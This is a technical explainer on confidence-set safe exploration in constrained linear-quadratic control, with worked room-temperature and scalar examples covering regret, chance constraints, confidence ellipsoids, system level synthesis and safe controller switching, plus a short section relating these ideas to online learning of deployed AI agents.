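# Confidence-set safe exploration, from linear-quadratic control to the online reinforcement learning of deployed AI agents

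## The problem of learning on the job without breaking limits

Confidence-set safe exploration is a family of methods for learning to control an unknown system while keeping it within set limits. The algorithm collects data as it runs, works out which systems are consistent with the data, and takes only actions that would be safe in all of them. These methods come from adaptive control, a branch of control engineering where a controller learns about a machine or process while running it. They overlap with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward or cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard RL algorithms mainly optimise task performance and do not guarantee that safety constraints will hold during training or after deployment.

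### A room with unknown insulation

*Online Optimal Control with Affine Constraints* (Li, Das and Li, 2020) simulates an air-conditioned room on a 30 °C day, with a target of 24 °C and limits of 22 and 26 °C. The room's temperature is the *state*, and the *safe region* is the range between the limits. The air flow is the *action*, or *input*. The *policy*, or *controller*, is the rule that picks a new action every minute from past observations. *Noise* is any disturbance that the controller cannot predict, such as someone opening a door.

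A linear system ties these together:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the input and w(t) is the noise. For the room, x is the temperature in °C above the target, and u is the air flow above the level that holds the room steady. With one-minute steps, A is about 0.9 and B is about −0.6 in the simulated room. When u is 0, about nine tenths of any deviation remains after one minute, and each extra unit of air flow cools the room by about 0.6 °C. Better insulation moves A closer to 1. In larger problems, x and u are lists of numbers, and A and B are matrices.

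The same form of equation applies to different buildings, but its coefficients vary. *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based MPC with Partially-Unknown Cost Function* (2021) uses a room model with 15-minute steps and a coefficient of 0.64 in place of A, so 64% of a deviation remains after one step. In Li, Das and Li's room, only about a fifth would remain after the same 15 minutes (0.9 to the fifteenth power). A controller tuned for one of these rooms would make wrong predictions in the other, so it has to learn the coefficients of the room it controls.

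It also needs a measure of success, usually a quadratic cost. For the room, this is q x(t)² + r u(t)² at each step, where q and r weight discomfort against energy use. A two-degree error adds four times as much discomfort cost as a one-degree error. The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) problem is to control a linear system while minimizing this kind of cost. When A and B are known and there are no limits, the best controller has the linear form u = −Kx for some fixed K. This result does not carry over to problems with limits. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, point out that the constrained problem has no closed-form solution even when the system is fully known.

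Theorists therefore compare a learner with the best policy that someone with full knowledge of the system could choose from a specified class. *Regret* is the learner's total cost minus that policy's total cost. If regret grows like √T over T steps, a run a hundred times longer has ten times the regret, and the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

The choice of which class of controllers to compare the learner with matters. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, use the best linear controller that obeys the same limits. Schiffer and Janson use a stronger baseline, a linear controller that holds the expected next state at the limit whenever that state would otherwise cross it. This baseline handles lopsided limits, such as two degrees of room above the target and one below, better than a plain linear controller, which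 has to react symmetrically.

Low regret alone is not evidence that a learner is safe. The comparison policy has to respect the limits, so a learner that ignores them can outperform it and have negative regret.

### Why learning and safety conflict

Suppose the controller always adds one unit of air flow per degree of excess heat, so that u = x. The next temperature is then 0.9x − 0.6x = 0.3x, plus noise. The controller can estimate the 0.3 from this data, but it can't learn that A is 0.9 and B is −0.6, because 0.7 and −0.4 fit just as well. To tell these pairs apart, it must sometimes depart from its rule. Control engineers call such variation *excitation*. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) adds random noise to the input for this purpose. In the paper's error bound, halving that noise doubles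 the estimation error, and restoring the accuracy takes about four times as many steps.

Every such departure uses up some of the distance to the limits. In the simulated room, noise can shift the temperature by up to about 1.2 °C a minute, so to guarantee staying within 2 °C of the target, the controller must keep the *expected* next temperature within 0.8 °C of it. At 25.5 °C, a controller with an exact model of the room could safely add between 0.92 and 2.5 units of air flow, where 2.5 is the machine's maximum.

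Now suppose it knows A but only knows that a unit of air flow cools the room by somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9 °C. If cooling is weak, it needs at least 1.83 units to bring the temperature back in time, and if cooling is strong, anything above 2.39 units overshoots. Only air flows between 1.83 and 2.39 units are safe for every plausible room, so it cannot run a large, informative test of the machine. If the range widens to 0.2–1.2 °C, no action is safe in every case.

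So the learner has to start with some knowledge. Schiffer and Janson state that if the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped, with no largest possible value) and nothing is known about A and B, any first action breaks the limits for some possible system. They assume a known range for the coefficients and a *starting safe policy*, one known to be safe before learning begins. Hutchinson and colleagues assume a starting policy that meets the limits with some margin. Li and colleagues need the initial range to be small. If it is too large, they suggest running a safe policy first and using its data to narrow the range.

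The *safety margin* is the gap between the real limits and the tighter limits the learner works within. It allows for estimation error, exploration noise and the effects of changing policy, but it can also worsen performance. When Li, Das and Li raised the margin in their room from 0.04 to 0.4, the temperature stayed further from the limits over 1,000 simulated trials, but regret got worse. Their controller already knew A and B, so the extra regret came from the larger margin and not from learning.

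### Three promises that all go by the name "safe"

Papers on safe learning differ in what they promise, and the differences are large enough to decide whether a result is of any use. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. For present purposes three promises matter:

- **Per-step:** at every step t, the probability that x(t) is in the safe region is at least 1 − δ.
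- **Whole-run:** the probability that x(t) is in the safe region at *every* step is at least 1 − δ.
- **Average:** the expected number of violations over a run, or their expected total cost, stays below a budget.

The per-step and whole-run promises are both *chance constraints*, limits that must hold with at least a stated probability. The per-step promise applies that probability to each step separately, while the whole-run promise applies it to all the steps together. Over 10,000 one-minute steps, about a week in the room, a per-step δ of 0.05 permits up to 500 expected violations, or more than eight hours outside the limits, whereas a whole-run δ of 0.05 means that, on average, at least 19 out of 20 such weeks pass without a violation.

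The 500 violations can also fall in very different patterns. Each pattern below averages 500 per run.

| How the violations fall | Per-step promise, δ = 0.05 | Whole-run promise, δ = 0.05 | Average promise, budget 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step fails independently with probability 5% | Kept | Broken: almost every run has a violation | Kept |
| One run in 20 fails at every step, the others never | Kept | Kept | Kept |
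| Every run fails for its first 500 steps, then never again | Broken | Broken | Kept |

The average promise is the weakest of them. A learner can keep it while doing all its damage early, when it has learned least. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that much work on constrained RL enforces limits only on average. Even the best policy under an average limit can behave erratically. In a small test problem, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the best policy under a limit on expected damage with the best policy under a hard cap of five units. The capped policy did five units of damage in every episode, while the other policy's damage varied widely between episodes.

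The whole-run promise is the strictest for a given δ, but it does not bound how bad a failing run can be. In the table's middle row, for example, the failing run spends the entire week outside the limits.

The *union bound*, or Boole's inequality, is a standard tool for getting from per-step risks to a whole-run risk: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses it to split one overall risk into a share for each constraint. Splitting a 5% risk equally over 10,000 steps allows a risk of 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005 per step, which is 10,000 times stricter than the per-step guarantee above.

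The shares can differ between steps, and in an endless run they must, because any fixed positive risk per step eventually adds up to more than the total. *RECREG* (2026), a method that overrides a learning policy with a safe backup when necessary, allows a different risk budget at each step as long as the budgets sum to no more than the total risk allowed for the run.

Wachi and colleagues use a closely related inequality, in which the chance of any violation is at most the expected number of violations. This also links the whole-run and average guarantees. An average budget of 0.05 violations per run ensures a whole-run risk of at most 5%, but a budget of 500 gives no useful limit on that risk. Mestres and colleagues likewise find that a suitably chosen average-cost constraint can imply a whole-run constraint, but that the two are not equivalent.

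The union bound ignores correlation between steps, as *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) points out, so it can be stricter than necessary. If steps fail independently, the bound is almost exact. For a 5% risk over the whole run, it allows a risk of 0.000005 per step, while the exact allowance is 0.00000513. If failures share a cause, as in the table's middle row, the bound can be off by a factor of thousands.

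Li and colleagues assume that the noise has a known maximum. They choose actions that are safe for any noise up to that maximum and for every system in the current *confidence set*, the set of systems that the data have not ruled out. The state can then leave the safe region only if the true system is outside the set. They allocate the risk that it is once per learning episode rather than once per step, allowing episode e a probability of p/(2e²), where p is the risk allowed for the whole run. These probabilities add up to at most about 0.82p, however many episodes there are, so all states stay within the limits throughout the run with probability at least 1 − p.

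That approach does not work with Gaussian noise. Hutchinson and colleagues translate a chance constraint into a cap on how much the system may fluctuate once it has settled. For a temperature centred on 24 °C with an upper limit of 26 °C, a per-step δ of 0.05 allows a standard deviation of 1.22 °C, while a δ of 0.000005 allows only 0.45 °C. Gaussian noise with the same spread as in Li, Das and Li's simulation would add a new disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.69 °C every minute. No controller can cancel a disturbance before it happens, so even one with a perfect model of the room could not meet the stricter target.

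This partly explains why recent theorems offer different guarantees. *Near-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) allows Gaussian noise and gives the per-step guarantee. In an experiment in that paper, the required probability is only 0.9, which would permit 1,000 expected violations over 10,000 steps. Schiffer and Janson give a whole-run guarantee under Gaussian noise, but it covers only the *expected* next state. With high probability, the controller never aims outside the limits, though noise may still carry the temperature there. All of these results are sound, but a reader who sees only the word "safe" could easily confuse them.

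### From a room to an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. Training one online after deployment means updating its policy from the outcomes of its live work, so each new version serves real users while producing the data for the next. The conflict is the same as in the room. An agent that never tries anything new has little to learn from, but some of the new things it tries may do irreversible harm.

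The risk allowed per task shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Splitting a 5% whole-run risk equally over a million tasks leaves 0.00000005 for each. It also becomes less clear what counts as a step, which might be a single command, a whole task, or a *checkpoint* (one saved version of the model's weights). Mestres and colleagues, who work with robots, bound the constraint violation of every policy produced during training, and their allowance for failure grows in proportion to the number of updates.

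The room's controller had an equation of known form, a temperature that anyone can measure, limits written in the same units, and a safe policy to start from. An AI agent may lack some or all of these. Which parts of the control method still work when some are missing, and what would developers have to know or build to make the other parts work?

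## Estimating the system and acting safely for every plausible one

The full method starts from data. At every step the controller records the state, its input and the state that followed. From these records it has to work out A and B, and also how wrong its estimates could be. The usual tool is *least squares*, the method behind most line-fitting. With one state and one input, the unknowns are two numbers, a and b, and the learner picks the pair that minimises

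Σ (x(s+1) − a x(s) − b u(s))² + λ(a² + b²)

The sum runs over all past steps s, and each term is the squared error of one prediction. The last part is a small penalty on large coefficients, which makes the method *regularised* least squares. The penalty ensures that there is always exactly one best pair, written â and b̂, even after only a few steps, when many pairs would otherwise fit equally well. If the state has several components, the learner runs one regression per component, since each row of A and B predicts a single component.

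### The confidence set

The standard way to bound the error of â and b̂ comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. A linear bandit is a simpler problem than control: the learner repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward that depends linearly on it, plus noise. The regression is the same, though, so the result carries over. Their confidence set contains every pair (a, b) that satisfies

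√( λ(Δa² + Δb²) + Σ (Δa x(s) + Δb u(s))² ) ≤ β

where Δa = a − â and Δb = b − b̂. The sum compares predictions. Each term is the squared difference between the next state that (a, b) predicts at step s and the one that the best fit predicts. A pair therefore stays plausible as long as it would have made nearly the same predictions as the best fit on the data so far. Drawn on paper with a and b as axes, the set is an ellipse (an *ellipsoid* when there are more unknowns). It is narrow in directions that the data have tested well and long in directions they have barely tested.

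The radius β has an explicit formula:

β = R √( 2 log( √(det V / det λI) / δ ) ) + √λ S

- R measures the noise. Large disturbances must be at least as rare as under Gaussian noise with standard deviation R. Noise confined to an interval of length 2R and centred on zero also qualifies.
- δ is the probability that the set misses the true system. It sits inside a logarithm, so a much smaller δ costs little.
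- V is the matrix λI + Σ z(s)z(s)ᵀ, where z(s) stacks the state and the input at step s. Its determinant grows as the data become more plentiful and more varied. This makes β grow too, but only like the square root of a logarithm, while the sum on the left of the inequality grows in proportion to the data. The set as a whole shrinks.
- √λ S pays for the penalty, which pulls the estimates towards zero. S is an upper limit on √(a² + b²) for the true system. A larger λ raises this term, and a smaller one raises the logarithm.

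R and S can't come from the regression, so someone has to supply them from prior knowledge before the method addresses safety.

### Why the learner may choose its own data

Textbook error bars assume that the experimenter fixed the inputs in advance. A controller chooses each input based on earlier noisy measurements, which can bias its estimates. Suppose a learner tries two fan settings once each and drops the one that did worse. If that setting did worse only because of noise, its estimate stays too low because the learner never measures it again. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues remark that several earlier papers on bandits made mistakes because they overlooked this dependence.

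Their proof, which they also give in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), gets around it with an argument about betting. The learner fixes z(s) before the noise w(s) arrives. Given everything up to that point, the product w(s)z(s) therefore averages zero, however the learner chose z(s). A running total M(t) of such products is a *martingale*, the mathematical model of a fair game. For any fixed vector v, the quantity

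exp( v·M(t)/R − ½ Σ (v·z(s))² )

then behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and never gets better than fair odds. Its expected value stays at or below 1 whatever rule picks the inputs. Averaging this quantity over all vectors v, with bell-shaped weights, gives a single number that depends only on M(t) and V, and this is where the determinant comes from. A non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 can exceed 1/δ with probability at most δ. Rearranging that statement gives the first term of β.

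The argument also holds at a random stopping time, since a gambler cannot beat a fair game by choosing when to leave. If we let the stopping time be the first moment the bound fails, we find that the probability that it *ever* fails is at most δ. So one δ covers the whole run, with no union bound over steps. Li and colleagues instead use an error bound for a fixed amount of data, so they have to divide their risk between episodes.

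Smaller confidence sets can improve performance considerably in practice. In a two-dimensional bandit test over 10,000 steps, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report an order-of-magnitude improvement over an algorithm that used an earlier, larger set. They also found that the learner can wait to recompute its choice until det V has grown by a constant factor, which happens only about log T times in T steps. In one experiment, waiting took some 350 times less computation for similar regret. Theorists are still refining such bounds. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) concerns versions that do not grow with the number of unknowns.

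### How fast the set shrinks

Suppose a system has a = 0.9, b = 1 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its controller applies u = −0.9x plus a random push. As in the room example, only the pushes make it possible to estimate a and b separately. Without a push, the pairs (a, b) = (0.9, 1) and (1.08, 1.2), for example, predict the same next state.

With δ = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and S = 2, the formula gives roughly these guaranteed ranges for b:

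| Steps | β, pushes of 0.2 | Range for b, pushes of 0.2 | Range for b, pushes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.87 | ±0.45 | ±0.87 |
| 10,000 | 3.11 | ±0.16 | ±0.30 |
| 100,000 | 3.33 | ±0.05 | ±0.10 |

The size of a push is its standard deviation. A hundred times more data narrows the range about ninefold, slightly less than the tenfold of a pure 1/√T rate, because β grows slowly. Halving the size of the pushes roughly doubles the range. Both happen because T pushes of size s add about s²T to the part of V that separates a from b, and the error is β divided by the square root of that amount, so it shrinks roughly like 1/(s√T).

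Li and colleagues prove the same rate for larger systems, with an extra factor of √(n + m) for n state components and m inputs. Their bound also covers nonlinear controllers, as long as states and inputs stay bounded. This matters because a controller that respects limits is often nonlinear.

After 1,000 steps with pushes of 0.2, an ordinary 95% interval for b would be about ±0.15, a third of the width in the table. The table's range is wider because it must be valid at every step of the run, for both coefficients together, under any rule for choosing inputs. A safe controller has to be more cautious as a result.

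Researchers first used confidence sets in linear-quadratic control to improve performance. In *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011) considered systems without constraints and chose actions *optimistically*, as if the true system were the one in the set with the lowest achievable cost. Their regret bound grew as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and they described it as the first for the problem. However, the algorithm was hard to compute, and the bound grew exponentially with the dimension of the system. Later researchers found efficient methods with the same rate, and some of them conjectured that regret could grow as slowly as log T.

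Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that it cannot. They built a family of systems that all look identical while the controller u = −Kx is running, as the two pairs above do, and showed that a learner with low regret must tell them apart. To do so, it must deviate from the controller, which adds regret. A rough calculation gives the rate. Deviations of size s add about s² of regret per step, or s²T over the run. They leave an estimation error of about 1/(s√T). Acting on wrong estimates adds regret that grows with the square of this error, about 1/(s²T) per step, or 1/s² over the run. The total, s²T + 1/s², is smallest when s² = 1/√T, which makes both terms equal √T.

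Simchowitz and Foster also showed that a simple method reaches this rate by acting as though the current estimate were exact and adding random noise. So the confidence set is not needed for choosing actions when the system has no limits. It is much harder to do without when there are limits, because an error in the model may lead to an action that breaks one.

### From the set to a safe action

Safety requires *pessimism*, which means judging each action by the worst system in the set. Suppose the state is x = 2, the expected next state ax + bu must lie between −1 and 1, and the estimates are â = 0.9 and b̂ = 1.

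If they are exact, the expected next state is 1.8 + u, so u has to lie between −2.8 and −0.8. A controller trying to save effort would choose −0.8, the allowed action with the smallest magnitude.

If each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.1, the safe range for u shrinks at both ends. The upper limit is hardest to meet when a = 1.0 and b = 0.9, because the deviation persists and the input is weak. Then 2.0 + 0.9u must not exceed 1, so u can be at most −1.11. The lower limit is hardest to meet when a = 0.8 and b = 1.1, because a strong push overshoots. Then 1.6 + 1.1u must be at least −1, so u must be at least −2.36.

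With errors of up to 0.5, the same calculation shows that u must be at most −3.6 if a = 1.4 and b = 0.5, and at least −1.2 if a = 0.4 and b = 1.5. No u satisfies both, so no single action is safe for every plausible system, even though each system has a safe action.

These cases follow one rule. If both errors are at most e, an action is safe for every plausible system exactly when

|âx + b̂u| + e(|x| + |u|) ≤ 1

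This holds for errors small enough that the sign of b is known. The second term is the safety margin for estimation error. It is proportional to e, and it is larger for states farther from the target and for larger actions. At x = 2, no action is safe once e exceeds 0.26. Near the target, much larger errors are tolerable. At x = 0, every action between −0.67 and 0.67 is safe even with errors of 0.5.

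Schiffer and Janson apply this worst-case test in their one-dimensional algorithm, which begins by following an initial safe policy for √T steps. At each step of the main phase that follows, the algorithm proposes an action, computes the lowest and highest actions that pass the test, and moves the proposal to the nearer of the two if it lies outside that range.

Using a single error limit e for both coefficients turns the confidence set into a square, which can discard much of the information in the data. The ellipse supports a finer test, with β √(zᵀV⁻¹z) as the margin, where z = (x, u). After 1,000 steps with pushes of 0.2 in the earlier example, a and b are each uncertain by about 0.45, so the square leaves no safe action at x = 2. But the controller has played actions close to u = −0.9x a thousand times, so the data give a quite precise estimate of their effect. If the estimates of a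 and b are 0.9 and 1, u = −1.8 keeps the expected next state within 0.34 of zero for every system in the ellipse. The test allows every action from about −2.37 to −1.23, which is nearly as much freedom as with errors of ±0.1 on both coefficients.

So a learner may know very little about a system and still know that its usual actions are safe. It is uncertain about actions that differ from these, which are also the ones it would learn most from.

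### What the learner has to know before it starts

With errors of 0.5, the learner cannot safely collect the data that would shrink the set, because it has to act to get data and no action is safe for every system in the set. Schiffer and Janson, and Li and colleagues, assume some starting knowledge to rule this case out. In *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Tu and colleagues (2019) likewise assume a bounded set of possible systems, and write that no safety guarantee would be possible without such knowledge.

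A bounded set is not enough for safe exploration, as the borderline case shows. With errors of 0.26 at x = 2, practically the only safe action is −1.8, so the controller can stay within the limits but has no freedom to experiment at that state. With errors of 0.1, the same action keeps the expected next state within 0.38 of zero. This leaves an unused distance of 0.62, the *slack* of the starting safe policy, which exploration uses up. Since b could be as large as 1.1, the controller can add pushes of up to 0.56 in either direction.

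Schiffer and Janson impose almost exactly this requirement on their starting controller, which must keep the expected next state at least b/log T inside each limit. Their algorithm begins by adding random pushes of size 1/log T, which change the next state by exactly b/log T. For a run of 10,000 steps, the pushes are about 0.11. The starting controller needs this slack at every state that noise is at all likely to produce, not only near the target. In the scalar example, x = 2 is such a state, which the system can reach only through noise because the controller never aims beyond 1.

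Li and colleagues assume that some linear controller satisfies the limits with slack, and their whole safety margin must fit within that slack. The part of the margin that covers estimation error is proportional to the radius of the initial set, just as the margin in the scalar rule is proportional to e. Their regret theorem requires this part to be at most a quarter of the available slack. They also start the system at or near its target, and note that from a state too far away, there may be no policy that can keep it within the limits.

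These assumptions are mild for a room or a motor. An engineer usually knows that a heater will not cool the room and that its power is within a factor of two of the number on the label, and can often point to a crude controller that has run without trouble for years. But every probability in the theorems is conditional on the true system lying in the initial set, so the guarantee does not apply if the system lies outside it.

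### Planning for the whole run

The scalar test checks only the next step, which is not always enough. Dean and colleagues test their method on a *double integrator*, a standard model of something like a cart on a track. Its state consists of a position and a velocity, which must both stay between −8 and 8. At each step the position changes by a tenth of the velocity, and the input changes only the velocity. If the cart is at 7.9 and moving at 5, its expected next position is 8.4 whatever the input, so the controller must brake before the cart reaches that state.

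A safe controller therefore has to keep all future states within the limits for every plausible system and every possible sequence of disturbances. Dean and colleagues assume that each disturbance has a known maximum size σ_w. Searching directly for a suitable gain K in u = −Kx is awkward because the effect of a disturbance t steps later depends on the t-th power of A − BK, which can give the set of acceptable gains a complicated shape.

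They avoid this with *system level synthesis*, a technique that designs the behaviour of the controlled system first and derives the controller from it. The unknowns are the responses Φx(t) and Φu(t), which describe how far a unit disturbance moves the state and the input t steps later. The state is then a plain weighted sum of past disturbances,

x(k) = Φx(1)w(k−1) + Φx(2)w(k−2) + …

plus the fading effect of the starting state. Some controller produces the chosen responses as long as they obey the system's own equation, Φx(t+1) = AΦx(t) + BΦu(t), starting from Φx(1) = I. Since everything is now linear in the unknowns, the limits become convex constraints, and a standard solver can find the cheapest responses that satisfy them.

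In the scalar system with a = 0.9, b = 1 and u = −0.5x, 40% of any deviation remains after each step. A unit disturbance therefore contributes 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on to the state at successive steps, which adds up to about 1.67. If no disturbance exceeds 0.5 in magnitude, a state that starts at zero stays within 0.5 × 1.67 ≈ 0.83 of zero.

When the model is wrong, the true system behaves like the estimated one under larger disturbances. How much larger depends on the sum of the model errors, each weighted by the responses it acts on. For errors of 0.1 in the scalar case, the sum is 0.1 × 1.67 for the state plus 0.1 × 0.83 for the input, which is 0.25. The effective disturbance is then at most 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 times its original size, and the state stays within 1.11. Checking the worst plausible system directly, with a = 1.0 and b = 0.9, also gives 1.11. With errors of 0.5 the sum is 1.25,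 and the method fails because the sum must be below 1. This failure is correct, because if a = 1.4 and b = 0.5, this controller lets deviations grow by 15% a step.

Dean and colleagues build this enlargement into the optimisation by tightening the limits. Their central safety theorem is that any controller that solves the tightened problem stabilises the true system and satisfies the constraints on state and input, so a solution is itself a certificate of safety. They contrast this with a common approach in *model predictive control*, where a controller repeatedly plans a short distance ahead. Designers using that approach often treat model error as an extra disturbance and bound it by the largest state and input that the limits allow. Wider limits then mean a larger assumed disturbance, so relaxing a constraint can make the controller more cautious. Dean and colleagues' bound does not depend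 on the limits in this way, though it gets worse as the starting state moves further out.

### Exploring under a robust controller

To learn, the controller adds a random push η of limited size to every input. Dean and colleagues treat its effect on the state, Bη, as another disturbance. They design the controller for disturbances of size σ_w plus the largest effect a push could have under any plausible B, and they tighten the input limits to leave room for the push. If the optimisation still has a solution, the controller can explore with pushes of that size without breaking a limit.

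In the scalar case, let the state limit be 1.5 and keep u = −0.5x. With an exact model, the learner could make pushes of up to 0.4, but with model errors of 0.1 it can push only up to 0.16. As the model improves, the learner can make larger pushes, which improve the model faster. A learner that starts with a poor model is therefore slow, because it is limited to small pushes that improve the model slowly.

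The safety promise in this phase is unusually strong. Provided that the initial error bounds are correct and the disturbances stay below their maximum, the constraints hold at every step with certainty. The failure probability δ only enters with the new estimates. After T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, their error is at most of order

(σ_w / σ_η) √((n + m)/T)

times a constant that grows with the controller's reaction to disturbances, and up to logarithms. Here σ_η is the size of the pushes, and the rate is again 1/(excitation × √T).

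Unlike the ellipsoid, this bound is hard to use in practice because its constants depend on the true system, which the learner does not know. Dean and colleagues acknowledge this and treat such bounds as a guide to which systems are easy to learn. For actual error bars they suggest methods such as the bootstrap, which re-estimates the system from resampled data and generally gives tighter ranges. An engineer who follows that advice has a theorem for the exploration phase but relies on an approximation to set the final controller's margins.

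Once exploration ends, the method designs a new controller from the better estimates. Dean and colleagues bound how much worse it can be than the best safe linear controller for the true system. Measured on the square root of the average cost, the relative excess is at most

4√2 (1 + M)(ε_A + ε_B ‖K*‖) ‖Φ*‖ + M

ε_A and ε_B are the errors in A and B, and ‖K*‖ and ‖Φ*‖ measure how strongly the ideal controller reacts and how long disturbances linger under it. The first part therefore shrinks in proportion to the errors. M is the price of tighter limits: the relative extra cost of a controller that knows the true system but has to keep additional distance from the boundary.

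M is exactly zero for small enough errors if the ideal controller never comes near a limit, but it stays positive for any error, however small, if the controller runs right up to one. The paper finds no formula for M and computes it case by case.

In the double-integrator experiment, disturbances were at most 0.1, inputs had to stay between −4 and 4, and the initial estimates were wrong by 0.1. With pushes of up to 0.5, the example trajectories stayed within the limits while the estimation error fell steadily over 400 trials. When the errors were only 0.001 and the controller added no pushes, it could start safely from states closer to the boundary. M changed abruptly between errors of 0.03 and 0.05. The controller was close to optimal for errors of 0.03 or less, but the tightened problem that defines M had no solution for errors of 0.05 or more.

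Safe exploration was thus possible at an error of 0.1, where the performance bound did not yet apply. This is encouraging because a learner can begin exploring safely before anyone can guarantee good performance. But the example has only two state components, one input and a known form of equation, and the sharp threshold suggests that modestly misjudging the initial error could determine whether there is any guarantee.

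### Why the controller stays fixed while it learns

The method of Dean and colleagues computes a controller at the start of exploration and does not use the new data to update it until exploration ends. A room might spend weeks under a needlessly cautious controller even though the first day's data would have justified a better one.

The obvious remedy is to recompute the controller periodically, which works well for systems without limits. For systems with limits, the certificate doesn't cover a change of controller during the run, because it holds only for one set of responses applied from a known starting state for the whole run. The new controller starts from a state still affected by disturbances that the old one handled, so the combination may cross a limit even if each controller would be safe when used alone from the beginning. The new optimisation may also have no solution from the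 system's current state.

Dean and colleagues leave this problem open. They write that an online version would need an analysis of *recursive feasibility*, meaning a proof that if a safe controller exists now, one will still exist at the next update.

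## Changing the controller without leaving the safe region

A small example shows how a change of controller can break a limit that both controllers respect.

### Two safe controllers and an unsafe switch

Take a system with two coordinates, p and v, which both start at 0. At each step noise changes each coordinate by at most 1, and the limit is |p| ≤ 2. Writing p' and v' for the next values and w1 and w2 for the noise, two controllers produce this behaviour:

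- **Controller 1:** p' = w1 and v' = 4p + w2
- **Controller 2:** p' = v + w1 and v' = w2

Under controller 1, p is pure noise, so |p| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 5. Under controller 2, v is pure noise, so |v| ≤ 1 and |p| ≤ 2. Either controller can run forever without breaking the limit.

If an engineer switches from controller 1 to controller 2 when v = 5, the next value of p is 5 + w1, which can be 6, three times the limit. Controller 2 is safe only if v is at most 1 in magnitude, which controller 1 does not ensure. Running a neutral controller for one step in between, with p' = w1 and v' = w2, removes the danger because it brings v back within 1 before controller 2 starts. A similar problem could occur when a developer replaces a model's checkpoint during a task, since the new version has to continue from the old one's unfinished work.

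Gradually blending the two controllers is no better here than switching between them. Halfway between them, the system follows p' = v/2 + w1 and v' = 2p + w2. A deviation in p moves to v and returns to p undiminished after two steps, so noise accumulates without limit. If this halfway controller runs from zero under the worst noise, p reaches 2.5 at the third step. The average of two safe controllers can therefore be unsafe even without any switching.

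A learner that updates its controller needs a way to describe controllers so that averages of safe controllers are also safe, and a rule for moving from one controller to another. Li and colleagues provide both in an algorithm that runs on a single trajectory, without restarting the system.

### Policies as weighted sums of past disturbances

They use *disturbance-action policies*, which respond to past disturbances. *Online Optimal Control with Affine Constraints*, the predecessor in which A and B are known, writes such a policy as

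u(t) = −Kx(t) + M₁w(t−1) + M₂w(t−2) + … + M_H w(t−H)

The gain K is fixed in advance and keeps the system stable. It can be zero if the system is stable by itself, as the room is. The learner adjusts only the weights M₁ to M_H. It can calculate each past disturbance by subtracting the state the model predicted from the state that occurred.

If a policy's weights stay constant, the state is a linear combination of past disturbances, as in system level synthesis, and the coefficients are linear in the weights. Averaging two policies therefore averages their effects on the state. In this form, controller 1 adds 4w1(t−1) to the next v and controller 2 adds w2(t−1) to the next p. Averaging the two controllers keeps |p| within 1.5.

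A simplified room shows what the set of safe policies looks like. Let x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with disturbances of at most 1 °C, a limit of |x| ≤ 2, K = 0 and two weights. A disturbance of 1 contributes 1 to the next state, 0.9 + M₁ to the one after, and 0.81 + 0.9M₁ + M₂ to the third. From then on its effect fades by a tenth per step. In the worst case all the contributions have the same sign, so the policy is safe exactly when

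1 + |0.9 + M₁| + 10 |0.81 + 0.9M₁ + M₂| ≤ 2

The factor 10 is the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which accounts for the fading tail. With M₁ and M₂ as axes, the safe policies fill a four-sided figure. With more weights and more limits, the figure becomes a *polytope*, a region bounded by flat faces. It is convex, which means that every policy on the straight line between two safe policies is also safe. The expected cost is a convex function of the weights, so a standard solver can find the policy in the polytope with the lowest expected cost, which is why Li and colleagues' algorithm runs in polynomial time.

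### Why the change has to be slow

Disturbance-action policies would make the switch between controllers 1 and 2 harmless, because controller 2 would respond to the latest disturbance in v and ignore the 4p that controller 1 had added. Other switches remain dangerous. Consider two policies from the room's polytope:

- **Prompt policy:** M₁ = −0.9 and M₂ = 0. It cancels each disturbance at the first opportunity and keeps |x| within 1.
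- **Late policy:** M₁ = 0 and M₂ = −0.81. It waits one step longer and keeps |x| within 1.9.

When the late policy replaces the prompt one, its first action corrects for a disturbance that the prompt policy has already cancelled. This unnecessary correction adds a new deviation of up to 0.81 °C. The temperature can then be off by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 °C, even though both policies are safe and the model is exact.

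If the learner spreads the change evenly over N steps, each step causes only 1/N of this double correction. Older errors fade as new ones arrive, so the total error is at most about 8.1/N °C. The late policy has 0.1 °C to spare, so the change has to take at least 81 steps, or 81 minutes in the room.

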